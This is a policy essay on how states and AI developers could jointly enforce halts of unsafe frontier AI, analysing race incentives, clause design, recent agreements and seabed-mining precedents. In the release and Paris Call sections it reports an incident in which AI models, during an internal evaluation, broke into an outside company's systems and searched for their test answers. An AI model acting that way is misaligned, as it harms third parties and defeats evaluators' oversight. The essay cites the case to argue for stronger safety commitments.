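# Collective Enforcement Commitments for Halting Unsafe AI Deployment

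## What a collective enforcement commitment is

A collective enforcement commitment is a promise by a group of states, companies or both to respond jointly if a frontier AI developer breaks or abandons agreed safety conditions. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. A safety condition is anything such a company has agreed to do, or not to do, before it develops, uses or releases a model. The joint response usually aims to halt the release or continued use of a model.

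A developer's own safety policy does not meet this definition, because the company can rewrite it alone. One country's AI law does not meet it either, because no other country has promised to help enforce that law. A joint declaration of principles also falls outside the definition if it lets each signatory decide after a breach whether to act.

States can make such a promise to one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict exports of AI chips to states outside it. Members would also take measures agreed beforehand, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions, against anyone working towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let a network of AI safety institutes,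 the government bodies that test models, pause development. In both designs, the promise targets developers who have made no promise themselves.

States and developers can also make the commitment jointly, so that each developer has accepted the condition the others will enforce. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has six states and ten companies as members, but it sets no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

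Developers can also make commitments to one another. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which, when one developer's model fails a safety test, that developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. Developers lack a government's power to compel a member that refuses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares two American self-regulation schemes and notes that the nuclear power scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's. It suggests this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions. Two schemes from other industries are limited evidence, but they suggest that commitments between developers would benefit from government backing.

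### Why one developer's halt may achieve little

The case for acting jointly rests on an argument about competition by Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote it. Responsible development takes money and time, and losing time is especially harmful if coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that cuts its safety work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut safety work too. Once all of them have done so, they hold roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem because all would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by defecting.

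A developer that halts alone can lose customers to its rivals, and it delays the capability it withholds by no more than its lead over the next developer. That delay might be short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a halt that only American developers observed would delay the capability by about seven months.

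The argument can be put as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival cooperating, that is, keeping up an acceptable level of safety work. Let *a* be the value to the developer of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting while the rival cooperates, and *d* of mutual defection. Cooperation pays when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

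Raising *p*, *a* or *b* helps, and so does lowering *c* or *d*. Askell and colleagues call these five factors high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

A numerical example helps explain what an enforcement promise changes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates a race between states to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The paper gives a state a payoff of *a* = 3 if both states cooperate, *b* = 0 if only that state cooperates, *c* = 4 if only that state defects and *d* = 2 if both defect, and warns that only the order of these values matters. If the other state cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth 2 + 2*p*. Defecting is worth more at every value of *p*, so greater trust in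 the other state does not make cooperating the better choice.

If the other parties penalise a lone defector so that *c* falls from 4 to 2, defection is worth 2 in every case, and cooperation is the better choice once *p* exceeds two thirds. If their response also keeps the defector's model off the market, the developer that waited keeps its customers and *b* rises from 0 to 2. Cooperation is then better at any *p* above zero. A fine would lower *c* but leave *b* at 0, which is a reason to prefer a response that stops the release.

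Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe these payoffs but reject them. They argue that racing raises catastrophic risks for the winner too, and that winning may not bring the domination that advocates of racing expect. If they are right, the situation is closer to what the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls a coordination problem, in which individual and collective interests mostly align. The parties would then need reassurance about one another more than they need penalties.

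Askell and colleagues also take seriously the reasonable argument that ordinary incentives are already enough to keep companies from deploying unsafe AI. Being early to market is valuable in pharmaceuticals, yet drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures. An AI company that sells a harmful product can likewise expect to lose sales and reputation and to face lawsuits. Being first may not be an advantage either. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction, and some studies find that their advantages often outweigh the leader's. Askell and colleagues concede that their assumption of a first-mover advantage may be false, and they present their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast. They add that companies that deal with each other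 repeatedly find cooperation easier than a one-shot game implies.

This counter-view is strongest where the injured person is the customer, can see the harm, and can recover the loss from the company. The risks that call for a halt mostly do not meet these conditions. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a large neural network by looking at it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer is able to pay. The counter-view is therefore a good reason to keep a commitment narrow and leave everyday defects to customers and courts, but a much weaker reason to have no commitment for the gravest risks.

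More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 statement that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also records disagreements among them. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. Anthropic had also asked for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. This testimony from interested parties shows that they believe they are in a race, which matters for *p*, but it does not measure how much the race has reduced safety work.

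### An invented case

Suppose ten states and four developers agree that if a model shows a dangerous capability in a test, and so fails it, the model will not be released until an independent evaluator confirms the fix. Developer A then drops this condition and announces a release in 30 days.

Developer A earns $20 billion a year, of which $12 billion (60%) comes from the ten states and $8 billion from the rest of the world. Its host state, the state whose law governs its headquarters or main operations, accounts for $6 billion of the $12 billion, and the other nine states account for the other $6 billion.

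The case is hard for two reasons. All ten states together control access to 60% of Developer A's revenue, but without the host state the share drops to 30%. The parties also have only a month, and a procedure that takes longer will produce a decision after the model is in use.

### The five parts of a clause

An enforcement clause needs five parts.

| Part | What it settles | What happens without it |
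|---|---|---|
| Safety condition | What the developer must do, or not do | Nobody can tell what would count as a breach. |
| Trigger | The event that opens the enforcement procedure | Everyone can see the breach, and nobody has to start. |
| Finding | The formal decision that a breach has occurred | Each party judges for itself, and those with most to lose see no breach. |
| Response | What each party must or may do after a finding | The parties agree that the developer is in breach, and the model goes on sale anyway. |
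| Lifting | The decision that ends a halt, and the conditions for it | The halt drags on after the danger has passed, or collapses when one party loses patience. |

The invented agreement contains little from this table beyond a safety condition. It has no trigger, so it is unclear whether the procedure opens when Developer A announces the release or only when it releases the model, which would waste the 30 days of warning. It also has no rule for making the finding, so it is unclear whether the host state's vote is needed, or whether the other three developers have votes at all. Finally, it specifies no response, so the nine other states could know that Developer A has broken its word and still have no obligation to each other to act.

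The agreement partly covers how a halt is lifted, since the model can be released once the evaluator gives its confirmation. But this covers only one model. Developer A has dropped the condition altogether, and fixing this model would not oblige it to test the next one. Older treaties give drafters little to copy. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulate how a single state withdraws. Ending a treaty is a bigger step than ending a halt under one, but drafters can easily leave out the criteria for either.

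The evaluator's task also needs careful wording. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute for the view that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A clause can more reasonably require the evaluator to confirm that a model no longer fails a named test.

### Release, internal use and training

The word "deployment" is ambiguous, so a clause that relies on it may not cover the activity that matters. It can mean external release, which makes a model available to people outside the company, or internal use, where the company runs the model for its own research, programming or tests. Training comes before both. Stopping training is a more severe measure than halting deployment, and if the parties intend it, they have to state it in the clause.

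The invented condition covers only external release, so Developer A could run the failed model inside the company indefinitely without breaching it. This gap matters because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder relays OpenAI's account that this happened during an internal evaluation involving GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access and searched for the answers to their test. A ban on releasing the more capable model would not have prevented this.

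If AI models can do a growing share of AI research, a developer under a release halt may keep using the model it cannot sell to improve its next one. Its lead over its rivals would then grow even though its sales had stopped. Extending the condition to internal use would prevent this, but compliance would be much harder to inspect because there would be no product on the market for outsiders to notice.

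Proposals that cover training as well as deployment usually set their thresholds by the amount of computation used, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed thresholds for international agreements ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Finke points out that even under a firm cap, better data and algorithms would continue to improve models.

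### Binding duties and political pledges

The parties must also decide whether the commitment will be legally binding. A binding commitment gives the other parties a legal claim against a signatory that fails to perform, while a political pledge gives them only grounds for complaint.

A treaty differs most clearly from a pledge when a state wants to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state may withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, a state has no right to withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. If the ten states in the invented case had signed a treaty without an exit clause, the host state ordinarily could not lawfully quit during the 30 days to shield Developer A, whereas it could quit a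 pledge immediately.

Making a commitment legally binding has a limited effect on compliance, though. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI treaty would be technically unable to stop one another's development, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Breaking a solemn public pledge also damages a party's reputation, if perhaps less severely. A pledge is also quicker to agree on, and companies can sign it alongside governments, whereas treaties are usually made between states.

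A draft can fail because it is not binding or because it lacks one of the five parts. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It is not binding and does not specify the technical thresholds that would trigger intervention, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Turning the same words into a treaty would make them binding, but the signatories would still lack a trigger.

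## What the present AI agreements oblige their signatories to do

Since May 2024, governments and AI companies have produced at least six agreements on advanced AI that a drafter might try to build on. None obliges a signatory to act when another signatory breaks its commitments. Most contain something like a safety condition, and several contain something like a trigger, but the trigger leads only to a company dealing with its own model or to governments talking to each other.

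| Agreement | Safety condition | Trigger | Finding | Response | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Each company's own risk thresholds | A model's risk reaches the company's threshold | The company decides | The company holds back its own model; the others owe nothing | The company decides |
| Council of Europe convention (September 2024) | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None for a developer's breach | Each state judges uses of AI for itself | Each state must consider a ban or moratorium; no joint action | Each state decides |
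| Call for Control (September 2026) | A request for testing before release, with no risk limits | Proposed capability thresholds, with no figures | None | A proposed meeting of states | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Four layers of controls and audits | A problem comes to light inside the company or in an audit | The company's own staff, auditor and board committee | The company fixes the problem | None |
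| Paris Call (November 2026) | National safety standards, a means of shutdown, and a common framework still to come | None | None beyond national oversight | None | None |
| US-China channel (September 2026) | None | An "incident", with no public definition | None | A warning to the other government | None |

### What companies promised about their own models

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the firmest promise of the six agreements. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks that set the level at which a severe risk from their models would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. No later agreement in the table contains such an explicit promise to hold a model back.

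This is nearly a complete enforcement clause, except that one company plays every part in it. The company sets the threshold, decides whether its model has reached it, and can rewrite the framework. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several others did publish frameworks. But when Anthropic gave up its promise never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient, a change recorded in CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, the other signatories had no duty to respond. (CeSIA is a French think tank on AI safety.)

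The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, has the same structure. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the companies accepted four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
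- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord, as reported in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Under that principle, Google has no obligation to act if OpenAI's auditor finds a fault. OpenAI has to fix the fault, but it has not promised to withhold the model until it does.

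On 3 December 2026, administration officials and the companies set dates. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will also announce by 31 December a timetable for technical controls meant to keep models out of systems they should not enter.

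These dates are an improvement because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have visibly missed a deadline. The Accord still creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it does not require companies to report safety problems to regulators. If an auditor found a serious failure in January, the Accord would give the government no right to be told. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin note that its recommendations would need to be backed by enforceable measures.

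### The only treaty among the six

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, but states outside Europe can join the convention. The United States signed it on the first day.

Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state that considers a ban and decides against it has complied. The provision also concerns uses of AI, so it suits a ban on some form of mass surveillance better than a halt to a model that has failed a safety test.

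The convention exempts much of what a halt would need to cover. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party might argue that the testing exception covers an incident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test, but ordinary training and much internal use of a dangerous model would probably remain exempt. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other measures to the same end.

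The convention creates a Conference of the Parties, where member states exchange information and make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text. States report to it on what they have done, and it can help settle disputes between them. The Conference cannot find a developer in breach or order a ban. It would be a reasonable place for states to compare their measures, but drafters would have to add enforcement powers.

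The convention enters into force three months after five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council, have ratified it. It binds only the parties that ratify it, so the Council's list of ratifications shows who has accepted its duties more reliably than the list of signatures does.

### Agreements to meet and to warn

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is mostly a set of requests. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, ask companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most of the signatories lead governments, so they are partly making these requests of themselves, but they set no standard or deadline for judging whether they comply.

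They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest any of the six comes to a trigger for joint action. The trigger would be what a model can do, whether or not its developer had broken a promise, so nobody would have to prove fault before states met. In the invented case from the previous section, the ten states could meet because of the failed test, without first arguing over whether Developer A's announcement was already a breach, but they would have no agreed next step.

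The institution does not exist. It would most need the United States, China, Britain and France, but Hindustan Times notes that none of them signed at launch. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that two days later, at the UN Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI must not drift towards "global governance".

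The United States and China did agree on something narrower that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

The channel has produced little in public since. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed humans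 should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This political understanding concerns armed forces and does not change developers' safety conditions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

A working channel would still be worth having. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu says it remains open whether the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

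Lee and Hedlin raise the more basic difficulty that the governments lack the information they would need to send. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents and dangerous capabilities. China's government has broad authority over its companies but divides AI supervision among several agencies. Even if both governments fixed this, the channel would carry only warnings, and the government that received one would have no duty to do anything about the developer.

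### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the only one of the six that several states and several developers signed together. President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four civil society groups.

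Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. According to the Canadian copy, the declaration is open to new endorsements and is being updated, which would account for the added states but not the missing company. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch copy includes verification among the matters that need urgent results.

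Unclear records of signatories and texts are a minor problem in a political declaration, but in an enforcement commitment they would let a developer accused of a breach dispute whether it was a party and which version it had accepted. Treaties deal with this by naming a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the authentic text and the list of parties. A commitment that companies can join also needs a depositary.

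The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta, though Stanciuc reports that Bessent took part in the discussions. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, is outside the agreement, as in the harder version of the invented case. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that have signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord. xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but are on neither list of Paris signatories.

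The declaration's promises vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and in line with existing practices. They "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and internal testing. A developer that neglected internal testing would violate the spirit of the declaration, but it would be hard to show that it had broken a promise.

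The shutdown commitment is the most useful part for a drafter. Developers promise to have "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including while a model is being trained or is running only inside the company. This avoids the gap in the invented agreement that let Developer A run its failed model internally. But developers promise only to have a means of shutdown, and the declaration does not name any circumstance in which they must use it. The words "within their control" also limit the promise, because a company cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

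OpenAI and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July, both signed. If this happened again, OpenAI would be expected to have a way to stop the models in the middle of an internal test, but it would still decide whether and when to stop them. The signatories also "recognize the value" of companies telling one another promptly about serious incidents, which is weaker than promising to do so.

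#### Must a signatory act when another fails?

The sentence that comes closest to requiring signatories to enforce one another's compliance is one in which they all commit to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". It most naturally means that each developer will obey the regulators it already answers to, because competent national authorities establish or recognise the standards and oversee compliance with them. A lawyer could argue that, since the states and companies make this promise together, each has undertaken to see that the others comply, but the role given to national authorities makes that reading difficult.

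How much this requires depends on the country. In France or the Netherlands, standards could come from the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, which has not signed. The signatories themselves may not agree on one standard soon. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

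The other candidate is the phrase "collective responses", which appears in the declaration's third commitment, on information sharing and early warning. The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential to prevent risks from spreading and to "formulate collective responses to emerging threats". They refer to threats in general and do not mention a signatory's broken promise as one. They also do not say what a response would be or who would take part. They recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation "would help, and what its scope could be".

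The Paris Call does not oblige its signatories to act together to halt an unsafe deployment. Suppose all ten states and four developers in the invented case had signed it. Developer A would have to disclose the failed model's known risks and keep a means of shutting it down. It could then release the model after 30 days unless a national authority had a standard that prevented it. The nine other states and three other developers could use an alert system to warn one another of the release, though Developer A would already have announced it. The declaration would require nothing more of them. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit found it unclear how the commitments would be enforced.

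The declaration is more helpful on the earlier parts of a clause. The signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, which could produce a shared safety condition. They want to align how they classify incidents, which a trigger would need. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and the governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, both of which would supply evidence for a finding. None of this would settle the response or the lifting of a halt, the parts most likely to cost a signatory money.

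### Whether to start with voluntary texts

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA criticizes the Paris Call for lacking enforcement power. The group made a similar complaint about the AI summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026, in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint"), after the seven pillars of the summit's declaration. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign CeSIA took part in, shows what the group would prefer. It holds that national efforts are too fragmented and that only an international agreement can make AI safe.

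The criticism is correct, but adding sanctions alone would not fix the Paris Call. It has no shared risk limits, so there would be almost no definite violations to penalize. A signatory accused of failing to support an evaluation could reply that the evaluation was not "appropriate". The agreement would have to define what counts as a violation, and how to establish that one has occurred, before it adds penalties or at the same time.

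The best argument for beginning with a voluntary text is that governments and companies can agree quickly on how to test models and what to call an incident while nobody risks a penalty, then write binding duties once those terms have settled. Voluntary texts can also gain members and detail. The Paris Call came seven weeks after the Call for Control, and France and Britain, both missing in September, are on the Dutch list. The White House Accord had no dates when the companies signed it but had several about two months later. Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time, which is a reason to want an incident channel before then.

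The record gives less support to the hope that voluntary agreements will become binding. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, reports that the physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark wanted the Paris summit of February 2025 to turn the voluntary promises of earlier summits, including Seoul, into requirements to test systems before deployment and share the results, but the summit did not do this. Weak agreements also don't reliably attract the states that matter. The United States refused to sign even the summit's vague final statement, and Britain refused because it found the statement too unclear. Membership growth is also patchy. Of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on either Paris list.

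AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects to pursuing a worldwide agreement. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, its director Matthias Spielkamp warns that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing European legislation and the laws against computer hacking now, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. His objection to waiting is fair, but his proposal is less persuasive as a replacement for an agreement, because hacking laws cover break-ins and may not cover the release of a model that has failed a test but has not yet harmed anyone.

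Governments can also conclude a binding agreement quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* urges them to set up a focused body for AI as quickly as they set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That agency rests on a treaty, which its founders concluded about a year after the oil embargo of October 1973. But they had just been through the emergency they were planning for, and AI negotiators may have to persuade governments that have not been through one.

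A drafter who starts with a voluntary text can make it harder for the text to stay voluntary by default. Olson suggests setting a deadline for creating binding international law. The Paris Call has no such deadline, and the White House Accord says only that it "may make sense" to codify its measures one day.

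## Binding a private developer through an international agreement

Even a binding treaty would not bind a developer directly, because treaties create duties for states, while a company answers to the law of the countries where it operates. Drafters can address this in four ways. The host state can promise to regulate the company. The company can sign a contract with an international body, or it can sign the commitment itself alongside the states. Member states can also agree to exclude any company on a shared list, the only option that needs no cooperation from either the company or its host state.

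### The host state's duty to regulate

The host state accepts a treaty duty and writes the safety condition into its own law. It then checks whether developers comply and orders a halt if one does not. If the state fails to do this, the other parties to the treaty can bring a claim against it, but not against the developer, which has broken only domestic law.

The host state's obligations depend on the treaty's wording. Treaties about private conduct often require a state to "ensure" that companies comply, and the fullest explanation of that word comes from the law on seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority oversees mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. A private company can get a contract there only if a member state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules.

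In 2010 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which was sponsoring a mining company, wanted to know what it might owe if the company caused damage. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the court for such matters. The Chamber answered in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

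The Chamber held that a sponsoring state has a duty of conduct, which means it must use adequate means and "do the utmost" to get the company to comply, but does not guarantee that it will. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. Besides passing laws, the state must enforce its rules with some vigilance and monitor the companies. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge improves. But a state that has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures is not liable for damage the company causes, so if the company cannot pay, the victim may go uncompensated.

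This due diligence standard would be demanding for the host state in the invented case. Frontier AI is risky and testing methods change quickly, so a law that was adequate when the host state joined might be inadequate two years later. Yet the host state would probably have shown due diligence if it passed a good law, funded an inspectorate, and ordered Developer A to wait, even if it then lost in its own courts on day 29 and the model went on sale.

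The opinion also describes "direct obligations", which a sponsoring state must meet in addition to its duty to ensure the company's compliance. They include assisting the Authority, applying a precautionary approach and conducting environmental impact assessments. Drafters can make ordering a halt a direct obligation. If the host state "shall order a halt within five days of a finding", the other parties can check compliance by comparing the dates of the finding and the order, whereas if it "shall ensure that developers observe a halt", they will have to argue about how hard it tried.

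This route fails if the host state stays out of the treaty. It can also fail if the host state joins and then sides with its developer. The Chamber worried that companies would seek sponsoring states "of convenience" with lax rules. That is a smaller concern for frontier AI at present, because the United States and China host most of the leading developers and both have enough officials to oversee them. The greater danger is that both governments want their own developers to win.

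### A contract with an international body

A contract gives the international body a claim against the company itself. For example, a company that wants to explore the seabed finds a sponsoring state and submits a plan of work to the International Seabed Authority. A commission of experts reviews the plan, and the Authority's Council of 36 member states decides whether to approve it. The approved plan becomes a contract when both sides sign. The contract gives the company exclusive rights to explore an area for 15 years, as the Authority explained in a court filing (International Seabed Authority, 2026). It also contains standard clauses that every contractor must accept, which require the company to file annual reports, answer the Authority's questions and let it inspect installations.

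Under the Convention, the Authority can suspend or terminate a company's contract if the company commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or disobeys a final binding ruling. For other breaches, or in place of suspension, it can impose a fine proportionate to the violation. The company can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and every member state must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court.

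These penalties would come too late for most AI halts. Except in an emergency, the Authority cannot carry one out until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its legal remedies. The emergency exception is a better model for an AI agreement because it allows the Council to order a company to suspend work immediately to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and the company can litigate afterward.

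The bigger problem is giving a developer a reason to sign. Only the Authority can offer an internationally recognised right to a patch of seabed. A new AI body would have nothing comparable to offer, because a developer needs no international permission to train or sell a model. Member states would have to provide the incentive, for example by reserving government contracts for developers that have signed.

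#### The Metals Company's turn to the United States

Even the Authority's offer loses value if a company can get a permit elsewhere. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to mine metal-rich nodules on the Pacific seabed. Two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority: Nauru Ocean Resources, the company behind Nauru's question in 2010, and Tonga Offshore Mining. After years of negotiations, the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining.

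In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that an American subsidiary would instead apply for permission to mine under United States law, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The United States has never joined the Convention, and a 1980 statute allows its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine beyond national waters. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to speed up its reviews. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), the statute is valid domestic law, but its legality under international law is disputed.

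The Authority's Council opened an inquiry in July 2025 into contractors at risk of breaching their contracts. A company spokesperson told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the subsidiaries were in full compliance. The Authority put questions to both subsidiaries on 16 March 2026. They did not answer, and on 30 May they sued, in the first contentious cases brought against the Authority under the Convention's seabed rules. Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (2026) objected to how the Authority was running the inquiry and to being treated as a contractor that needed "specific attention".

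In July the Chamber refused to suspend the inquiry and focused on ensuring due process, according to Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining. The same month, the Council extended the contract of Nauru Ocean Resources, which the Authority had been investigating for a year without making a finding. Governments insisted that the extension was "not a sign of approval" and that the outcome of the inquiry remained open, the Pacific news agency PINA reported.

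The American application moved faster but is also unfinished. In January 2026, NOAA began accepting a single application for both exploration and commercial mining. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) records. The subsidiary enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, and parts of the larger area overlap with the other subsidiaries' contract areas. The company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

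That decision is about certifying the application. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), a commentary in favour of the project, says NOAA would still have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments. A NOAA official has promised a first commercial permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter sympathetic to the industry. Conservation groups are also suing over an exploration application that NOAA has already certified, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced. The Metals Company has so far shown that a firm can apply outside the regime while keeping its contracts inside it, but has not yet shown that it can mine that way.

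The contracts in this case bind the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries but not the American subsidiary that applied to NOAA. The Authority therefore has to ask whether the first two contributed to what the third is doing. A contract with an AI developer should bind the parent company and every company it controls. Otherwise, the developer can release a failed model through a new subsidiary. Seabed negotiators have not yet solved this problem for future mining contracts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists statements of parent company liability among the issues still unresolved in March 2026.

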